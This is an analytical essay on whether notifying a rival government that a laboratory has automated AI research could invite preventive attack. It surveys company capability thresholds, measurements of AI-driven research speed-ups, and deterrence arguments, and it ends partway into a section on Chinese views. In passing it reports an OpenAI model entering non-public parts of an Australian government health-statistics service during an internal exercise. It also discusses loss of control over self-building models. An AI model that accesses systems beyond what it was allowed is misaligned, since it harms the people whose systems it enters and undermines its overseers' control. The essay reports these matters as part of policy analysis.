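# Automated AI research as a notification trigger that could invite preventive attack

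## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from helping with single tasks to running the whole process. Some researchers and officials want governments to warn one another when AI systems become dangerous, and the full automation of AI research is a natural trigger for such a warning. But the warning itself might give a rival government a reason to attack.

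Suppose a government learns that a laboratory on its soil can now run AI research without people. AI systems there choose the experiments, write the code, train the next model and judge whether it beats the last one. Officials can tell the government's main rival, which does not know, in the hope that both sides then take precautions, or they can keep quiet. If they tell, the rival's leaders will learn that their own programme may soon be hopelessly behind, at a time when the laboratory still depends on buildings, chips and power lines that an attack could damage. An adviser who expects the rival to attack the laboratory will recommend silence.

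### Terms

AI companies usually call the most advanced stage of research automation recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Writers on strategy also speak of an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems together design the next generation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that does this fully autonomously, and adds that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, though people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

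An intelligence explosion is a recursion that speeds up instead of levelling off, so that capability rises very fast. For example, if the first AI-built generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits inside two years. But if every generation needs at least four months of computing that can't be shortened, the pace settles at three a year. Anthropic expects such limits to matter. Its staff cite Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest remaining step caps the speed of a whole process, and report that human review of code has already become such a step. Once people are no longer involved at all, they expect the pace to depend on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

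A notice can report only that AI research has been automated. The rival's analysts will make their own forecast of whether an intelligence explosion will follow, probably with worse information than the notifying side has and a darker view of that side's intentions.

A notification trigger is an agreed event or threshold that obliges or prompts one state to inform others. The most detailed recent proposal covers incidents, meaning things that have gone wrong. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado set out eight criteria for an official to apply in order. The official asks whether AI was a cause of the event, and whether the event lies outside the scheme, as military use does. Some conditions then call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the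 removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer's systems, and a developer's loss of control. For everything else, the official considers patterns of related events, severity on a five-level scale, whether containment needs several countries, and irreversible harm that crosses a border. Near misses can also justify an alert.

Automated AI research is not among the triggers they name, and it would fit the scheme badly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. That was an incident, with a date, an intruder and a foreign government that had a grievance. A laboratory's research could begin to run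 without people even though nothing had gone wrong, and the laboratory may see the change as a success.

A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that the attacker expects to grow, as when a state bombs a half-built reactor. This differs from a preemptive attack, which answers an enemy who is about to strike, as when a state hits missiles while crews are fuelling them. Writing on AI often mixes the two words. The forum essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* describes rivals with incentives to act "pre-emptively" because they fear permanent subordination, which is a preventive motive. A state with a preventive motive usually has time to watch, bargain or catch up, and has a much weaker legal excuse if it attacks anyway. Very fast automated research would shorten that time. "Attack" here covers everything from covert interference with a project to a military strike.

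### The four premises

The claim breaks into four premises. Any of them could be false while the others are true, and the claim needs them all.

1. People can recognise the crossing, at about the time it happens.
2. A rival would see it as a threat to its survival.
3. A notice makes attack more likely than no notice would.
4. A state can stay silent, and gains by it.

Recognising the threshold is harder than the opening example suggests. Laboratories have written thresholds for automated research into their safety policies, but machines take over the work gradually, and two honest observers could disagree by a year about when they took over the last important part. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* goes further and argues that people will probably recognise the moment AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. If so, the first premise is weaker, because a threshold that nobody can see cannot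 prompt a notice. But the essay also concludes that a rival has more reason to act early when it cannot tell how close the other side is, and that reason exists whether or not anyone sends a notice.

The threat to survival rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader militarily. Barnett and Scher (2025) build a scenario on this idea in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI work. In their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, AI progress could upset the balance of power, so countries interfere with one another's projects or threaten to. This closely resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and that expecting this deters the bid. Barnett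 and Scher rate the risk of war in their scenario as high, and say that thinking about it is at an early stage. The scenario shows how the fear could arise, but it isn't evidence that any government holds that fear or would act on it.

The third premise is that a notice makes an attack more likely than silence would. Showing that a notice is alarming does not establish this, because the rival might find out anyway through spies, defectors or a leak, and a secret programme that comes to light may alarm its leaders more than an announced one. In an invented example, a rival that receives a notice attacks in one case out of ten. Without a notice, it discovers the crossing half the time and then attacks in three cases out of ten, and it never attacks if it discovers nothing. Silence then carries a 15 percent risk of attack, against 10 percent for the notice, and the premise is false. If the rival's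 chance of discovery is only one in ten, the risk under silence drops to 3 percent and the premise is true. The case for silence therefore depends heavily on how likely the rival is to discover the secret and how it reacts to the concealment.

Informed people differ on how well a state could keep its automated AI research secret. Anthropic calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and describes an enormous incentive to carry on quietly while others stop. Barnett and Scher, writing in May 2025, thought that visibility into AI projects was probably high because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, though they warned that this could change. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an outsider can find a large data centre but would struggle to see whether people or machines are directing the experiments inside it, which is what a notice would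 disclose. Even if the secret could be kept, the fourth premise would hold only if silence left the state better off overall, after counting any help or restraint that a notice might have brought.

### The further claim

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that this crossing is dangerous to announce. A stronger version of the claim, that no other crossing is as dangerous to announce, requires a comparison with the alternatives.

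The immediate triggers that Gomez and Machado list include the theft of a model's weights and an AI system helping somebody towards a biological weapon. A government that reports the first is reporting its own loss, and one that reports the second is asking others to watch for a common enemy. Neither is announcing that it is about to become much stronger, whereas a government that gives notice of automated research comes close to saying so. That is a good reason to rank automated research near the top of the triggers that could invite attack, but it doesn't show that it ranks first. A government that admitted to having lost control of a powerful system might also invite an attack, and the attacker would have a better excuse. A government that announced a way to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces would be declaring a danger that already exists rather than one the rival has to forecast.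 The claim that automated research ranks first could therefore be false even if the four premises are true, and a negotiator deciding what to put into a notification agreement would still have a problem.

### Why anyone would want such a notice

Loss of control is the reason that applies most widely. Anthropic describes a future in which misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended), now rare, becomes more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. The company presents this as one of several possibilities and says it is least certain about this part of its account. Barnett and Scher are far more pessimistic. They treat loss of control as the default result of building AI in the near term that greatly surpasses people, and human extinction as its likely consequence. On either view the damage would cross borders,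 so a rival has a legitimate interest in knowing that models have started to build their successors, even if it can't hope to catch up and doesn't want to attack.

Misreading is another danger. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Automated research could be misread in the same way. Unusual activity at a data centre, or a sudden restriction on who may enter it, looks different to an analyst who already knows the cause. Notification is meant to make such signs less threatening, but the claim rests on the fear that it might not.

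Early notice also leaves more time to intervene. Gomez and Machado object to reporting rules that wait for confirmed harm, because the developer who first sees the risk often cannot see the damage downstream, and by the time someone can, it may be too late to act. If each generation of AI systems arrives faster than the last, that argument gets stronger with every month of delay. But a notice early enough for other governments to help contain a problem is also early enough for a hostile one to wreck the project.

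A notice could also trigger a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic would like the world to have that option, and says that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Automated AI research is one plausible threshold for starting it. A treaty could instead forbid crossing that threshold, which would make a notice much less useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. No government has brought that proposal into force.

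### What states owe one another in December 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, which is the closest thing the two leading AI powers have to a duty to notify each other. Its public terms do not require either government to report the automation of AI research.

The channel began as an American proposal. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security and defended it as a move towards transparency between the top two AI powers. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the two governments then announced the channel in separate statements.

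*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House describing a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council describing one for "AI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the American wording does not mean that the channel is specifically for superhuman systems. Both governments refer to incidents, without mentioning a level of capability. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), which could matter if a notice caused alarm.

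In November, Bessent said that the wider dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would let either side alert the other to serious incidents. His remarks appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the public materials did not explain what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Two days later the presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

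Domestic reporting duties differ from a duty to notify another government. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the two laws that Gomez and Machado compare with their own criteria, require companies that develop AI to report incidents. A company's report to its regulator does not notify a rival government. Other international instruments may contain duties to share information about AI, but they would bind the United States and China towards each other only if both had joined.

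Under the channel's published terms, the government in the opening example could keep quiet without breaking a promise. It could also send a warning, since the terms don't forbid one. The two sides have not publicly defined a serious incident, so their negotiators could still include automated research in the definition or leave it out.

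## How the automation of AI research is defined and measured

A notification agreement that covered automated AI research would need a definition of it and a way to tell when a laboratory had achieved it. The obvious templates are the AI companies' safety frameworks, in which each company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the precautions it plans to take. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all list automated AI research. The companies wrote these frameworks to govern their own conduct and can change them at any time.

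### The companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for AI systems that can take over or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now tests only AI research. Because the definition itself links automated research to military power, a foreign analyst would not have to infer that the company sees a connection.

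Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, overall AI capabilities are improving, or look set to improve, at twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. This case also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, since extra staff or chips could have the same effect, and that the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

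Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding standard than it sounds. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. A laboratory progressing at double that rate would have to fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Doubling the researchers' productivity might fall well short of that, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress. Readers of an earlier version couldn't tell which doubling Anthropic meant, and the company clarified the wording in April (Anthropic, 2026).

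Anthropic used to have a lower level as well, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this level, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy. The July version has a single threshold for automated research, though Anthropic remarks in it that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may make sense. A government that had promised to notify its rival when a model reached the entry-level threshold would have lost its trigger just as models came close to it, without anyone acting in bad faith.

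The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if its effect, relative to 2024, is roughly like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

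OpenAI has tested its models for self-improvement by giving them problems from its own work. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), these included reproducing code changes that its engineers had made and solving research obstacles that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High for self-improvement in August 2025, and much stronger models have followed.

The forum essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains what would distinguish a superhuman research scientist from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card without outside evaluators. Government institutes and specialist firms had tested the model for biological and cyber risks. If a notice relied on the same kind of assessment,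 a rival would have to trust OpenAI's own evaluation.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The company tests models before release and also uses information about the pace of its own research, because outsiders might try harder than Google does to get a weapon recipe out of a model but are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research. This argument is sensible, but it leaves the best evidence inside the company. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment,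 with little external accountability.

A government also has to learn that the trigger has been met before it can notify anyone. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model has reached one of these levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Under that provision, the company might not tell officials about a model that reached the automation level if it judged the safeguards adequate.

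The table sorts the thresholds by what they measure.

| Framework | Heavy assistance | Measured acceleration | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No separate level | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | Critical: a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent |
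| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No separate level | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Models can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost |

These thresholds differ widely. A laboratory that tripled its pace through automation would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether tripling was "substantial", which it presumably would be. AI systems that cost three times as much as the staff they could replace would meet Anthropic's test for autonomy but probably fail Google DeepMind's.

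*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, uses a different standard. In the paper, an intelligence recursion requires the research to be fully autonomous. This standard concerns what a laboratory is doing, whereas the tests for autonomy in the table concern what its models could do. A laboratory whose systems could replace its whole research staff would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but it would not have started a recursion if people still chose every experiment.

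### What the companies have measured

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in June 2026, and most of them show a steep rise. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. That share covers code that went into production, and Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

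The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

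The speed test is better controlled. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so this result doesn't predict a 52-fold speed-up in training a frontier model. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows that within a year Claude went from useful to far better than people at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score.

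Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic picked out 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The 20 percent figure is probably more relevant to a threshold that requires replacing all the researchers.

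In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how far a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

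Task length is the closest thing to a general measure of how fast AI is progressing. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. On this measure alone, progress is 1.75 times as fast as before, a little less than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. But the figure doesn't show what caused the speedup, and it depends heavily on which models are compared. In Anthropic's own examples, task length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, so growth slowed from more than twentyfold in the first year to eightfold in the second. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more, was also near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

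Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The company was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

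A few weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much less reserved. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and Kavukcuoglu credited AI with both the faster schedule and the better quality.

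In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might fail completely, and that the public had an interest in knowing about the plan. September has passed, and whether OpenAI met the first goal depends on what an intern is expected to do. Anthropic reported in June that Claude already matched or outperformed skilled people at carrying out experiments that someone else had specified. The case that AI can do an intern's job is much weaker if the job includes recognizing when an experiment isn't worth running. Because a job title leaves this open, a notification agreement would need a test.

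### Why the signals disagree

Google's safety report and the chief's interview may both have been right. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed by a third because the easier ideas had been used up, and that AI assistance made up the loss. The capability index would stay on its old trend, even though AI accounted for a large part of the year's gains. Nobody outside Google can say whether this happened. A measured speed-up depends on a guess about how fast research would have gone without AI.

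Companies also add to the confusion by using the same term differently. Google's Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models. An intelligence analyst who knew Anthropic's stricter usage and read about his remarks might mistakenly report that Google had fully automated AI research.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of its autonomy, because people can decide what code should do without typing any of it. At Google, AI writes most of the code, but people steer nearly all of the changes. Amdahl's law also limits how much faster coding can speed up research. If a research result takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on writing code, and AI does the coding eight times as fast, the result still takes 65 days. Research would be about one and a half times as fast, a much smaller gain than the laboratory's code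 figures would suggest.

The bottleneck may then move to computing power. More ideas and faster code produce more experiments, which have to wait for the same chips. If a laboratory also buys more chips, both the automation and the extra chips will speed up its research, and its staff will struggle to separate the two effects. Anthropic's policy calls for separating them, and Google tried to do so when it explained Argon's score.

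### Three points at which a notice could be due

The columns of the table correspond to three moments at which a government might owe its rival a notice.

Heavy assistance begins when AI does most of the routine work and people set the direction. By their own figures, Anthropic and Google have already passed this point. A notice at this stage would cause a rival little alarm, because the rival could learn most of the same information from the companies' reports, and its own laboratories probably work in a similar way. The notice would also do little for safety, since it would not show whether people were about to lose their influence over the research.

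A notice of measured acceleration would be more informative and more worrying. From it, the rival could learn roughly how much faster the laboratory is moving than before and estimate how quickly a lead might grow. But the notice would come late, because OpenAI's indicator requires the pace to hold for several months before it counts. If a laboratory took three months to confirm that it was moving at five times its 2024 pace, it would make the equivalent of fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before its government could report anything. Anthropic's wording allows earlier notice, because the company can act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet measured. Officials would then have to send a warning based on a forecast, which other officials could dispute.

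Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have full autonomy in mind. A rival notified of it would learn that people no longer limit the pace of research, but not how fast the research is going. If chips are scarce, an autonomous laboratory might be no faster than one with a large human staff, and the notice would cause more fear than the facts justified. An agreement that covered only full autonomy could also miss a large speedup, because a government would not have to give notice of a laboratory that worked at four times its old speed with people still in charge of every project.

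Claims that automated research is the most dangerous threshold to announce usually refer to full autonomy, which is also the threshold whose date is hardest to establish. An inspector can count merged code or plot a capability index, but to establish autonomy they would have to judge whether the remaining people still make a difference to the research. A researcher who approves each of an AI system's proposals after a minute's reading and one who rejects half of them are both involved in the process, so human involvement alone doesn't settle the question.

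### Room to argue

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems complete 60 percent of research projects without human correction in January and 95 percent in December. The share rises by about three points a month, so no single month stands out. A government that prefers to stay silent can find a reasonable argument for doing so at every stage. In spring, people still choose the projects. By autumn they choose only a few, but the laboratory has also doubled its supply of chips, so nobody can prove that automation caused the faster progress. In December, a person still approves each training run. The companies' own definitions support each of these arguments, and an official could sincerely believe all of them.

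A rival can use the same vagueness to argue that the line was crossed long ago. It could cite Kavukcuoglu's interview, or a joint statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted in his newsletter. The statement, whose backers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, says that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

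The first premise, that people can recognise the crossing at about the time it happens, is therefore only partly true. Heavy assistance was easy to recognise. People would probably notice a large acceleration too, but some months late and while disagreeing about its cause. No current test for full autonomy could be expected to satisfy two rival governments. A notification trigger is still possible, because two governments can agree on an arbitrary line, much as legislators pick a voting age. But they would need a number that both could check, and companies currently produce most of the relevant numbers about themselves.

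## Why automated research could alarm a rival more than other capabilities

The second premise is that a rival would see automated research as a threat to its survival. Being six months behind in AI is an ordinary competitive problem, so the premise holds only if automation would turn a short lead into one too long to close, and if the leader could use that lead to overpower a state with nuclear weapons. Specialists dispute both conditions, and the rival's leaders would also have to believe that both were met.

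### How a short lead could grow

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates its research, and from then on moves s times as fast as the rival. Each month, the leader makes s months of progress at the rival's pace and the rival makes one, so the lead grows by s − 1 months. After t months, the lead is 6 + (s − 1)t months.

| Speed-up (s) | Where the figure comes from | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months |
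|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's October 2026 report of no significant acceleration | 6 | 6 |
| 1.1 | A small gain, for comparison | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 1.75 | Faster growth in the length of task that models can complete | 10.5 | 15 |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | OpenAI's Critical level | 30 | 54 |
| 10 | Invented, as an extreme case | 60 | 114 |

A government that was calm about a lead of 6 months would stay calm about 6.6 months, but it might not stay calm about 60 months, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. However, the thresholds in the table are definitions rather than forecasts, and no laboratory has reported what happens to s once people are no longer involved in the process at all.

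The formula assumes that the rival never speeds up, which is unlikely. Suppose the rival automates its own research when it reaches the point where the leader did, six months later. Both sides then move at the same speed, and the gap stops growing. At s = 10, it stops at 60 months of progress at the old pace, although the rival still reaches each new capability only six months after the leader. Officials in the rival's government could therefore put the gap at either six months or 60, depending on how optimistic they are.

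Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of the capability gap is what matters, and that a country does not win by reaching some threshold a week early. Delaney adds that a rival might avoid falling far behind by quickly imitating the leader or stealing its models. Under the assumptions above, a leader at s = 10 would be 33 months ahead three months after automating. If the rival's spies then copied the leader's best model, the two would be level the next day. If the rival were China, it might fall behind again even with the same models, because it has less computing power.

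The formula also holds s constant, whereas in an intelligence explosion s would keep rising. A simple growth model shows what that would require. In the model, the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the speed of research. Each doubling will probably take more research than the last, since the easier ideas have gone. If it takes three times as much, it lasts one and a half times as long and progress slows down. If it takes one and a half times as much, it lasts three-quarters as long and progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes six months, the first four doublings would take about 49 months in the first case and about 16 months in the second.

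The dividing line in this model is a factor of two. The past is a poor guide to which side an automated laboratory would fall on, because human researchers did the earlier work while their supply of chips kept growing. In either case, Amdahl's law limits the speedup. If a tenth of the time needed for each result goes to training runs that better software can't shorten, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

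The speed of AI progress also determines whether a rival could do something about the leader's advantage. If AI advanced sharply within days, the rival might notice too late to act, and if progress were slow, the leader might never get far enough ahead to be dangerous. Delaney thinks a change over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

### Fear of the leader and fear of its machines

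In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe two reasons for a rival to fear the leader's project. The leader might keep control of a very capable AI and use it to dominate other states, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to consider sabotage in either case.

A notice that eases one of these fears can worsen the other. Suppose it comes with proof that the laboratory's staff can halt every system within a minute and that the systems reliably do as people ask. That proof would somewhat reassure a rival worried about runaway machines, but it would also show a rival worried about domination that the leader will be able to use what it builds. Evidence of sloppy control would have the opposite effect. Delaney treats a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence as no better for China than American dominance, so a notice would have to address both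 fears.

The two fears also lead to different demands. A government that feared only loss of control should be willing to stop its own project too, since its own AI could escape control. A government that feared only domination by a rival would want to catch up, and would favor a joint halt mainly if it expected to lose the race.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter the leader

The 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of possible advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance by using next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic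 monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. They suggest that AI might do this by revealing the position of submarines, pinpointing every mobile missile launcher, confusing commanders with elaborate deceptions, or enabling a missile defence that could stop retaliation.

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that superintelligence would be decisive in this way. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of expert interviews, he reports that people who work on nuclear security "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". Delaney argues that a nuclear power is hard to disarm because it can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, it may act if it sees the attempt coming, and even an exotic attack would probably miss some weapons. If an attack disabled 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads,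 30 would remain. Better AI might raise the percentage, but the leading state could never rehearse the attack on the real arsenal, and it would be risking its cities if the first attempt failed.

This objection is strong against a strategic monopoly but much weaker against subnuclear dominance. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they are little use against a country that captures a rival's export markets, reads its officials' messages or covertly supports its opponents, because hardly anyone would believe a threat of nuclear war over such things. Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six principal risks from AI in September 2026, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen was warning about AI in general, but a ruling party that counts its own rule as part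 of national survival could feel mortally threatened even while all its missiles still worked.

A leading state might also be sure of winning and still decide that its losses would be too great. Delaney reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that would let a state get its way with negligible losses, which is a higher standard than a decisive advantage. The distinction would probably not reassure a rival much, since its safety would then depend on how the leading state weighed its losses against the gains.

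A rival could be afraid before any of these questions are settled. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi describes the pressure on a state to act before it is too late, since it doesn't know what it will face from a superintelligence. After weighing the objections, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered. The second premise is therefore plausible, but it depends on what the rival expects, and the nuclear objection gives a calm government good reason to wait.

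### How other warnings compare

The risk of sending a warning depends largely on what the recipient could do in response. The recipient has less reason to attack if it can protect itself in other ways, and even less if an attack would no longer remove the danger.

If a government announced an AI that could break into almost any network, its rival would learn that it is vulnerable today. The rival could patch its software, disconnect its most important systems and threaten to retaliate in kind. It would gain little by striking the laboratory, because attack tools are files and the government would keep copies elsewhere. If the notice included details of the flaws the AI exploits, the rival could use them to defend itself.

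A government has more reason to hide code-breaking than any other capability, because a rival that learned someone could read its messages would change its codes and cut off the intelligence. Fear of attack has little to do with this secrecy, unless the code protects nuclear command. In that case, a rival that suddenly distrusted its own orders might put its forces on higher alert until it replaced the code, and those weeks could be extremely dangerous.

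A warning about biological weapons concerns a common enemy, and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the danger under terrorism, separately from competition between states. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell and others called on countries to act together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). They warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level cyber capabilities within a year. A suspicious rival could still read a biological warning as a sign of a secret weapons programme.

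| Subject of the warning | What the recipient could do without attacking | What an attack on the AI project would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capability | Patch and isolate its networks | Little, once copies of the tools exist |
| Code-breaking | Change its codes | Little, and intercepted messages would stay readable |
| Help with biological weapons | Restrict its own models and improve its medical defences | Little, if other models can do the same |
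| Finding hidden nuclear forces | Move them, hide them better or raise their alert level | Little, if the leader has already deployed the system |
| Automated AI research | Speed up its own research, steal the model or bargain | Delay, perhaps long enough to catch up |

A rival warned about automated research has nothing specific to patch. Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, so the warning would concern an unknown series of weapons that will arrive on unknown dates. An attack could still delay them. Of the five warnings, this one gives a rival the clearest reason to attack the project itself.

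Automated research may alarm a rival more than other capabilities without being the warning most likely to start a war. A government that learned its submarines could be tracked might have only days to respond to a threat to its deterrent. If it learned instead that a rival had automated AI research, it would usually have months, and it would still be able to retaliate. It is therefore defensible to claim that crossing this capability threshold is the most dangerous to announce if the danger is an attack on a laboratory, but a notice about hidden nuclear forces probably carries a greater risk of nuclear war.

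### What Chinese leaders would make of a notice

A notice would alarm only a recipient that believed in the danger. Americans who discuss this often assume that China does, but Chinese sources describe self-improving AI in several inconsistent ways.

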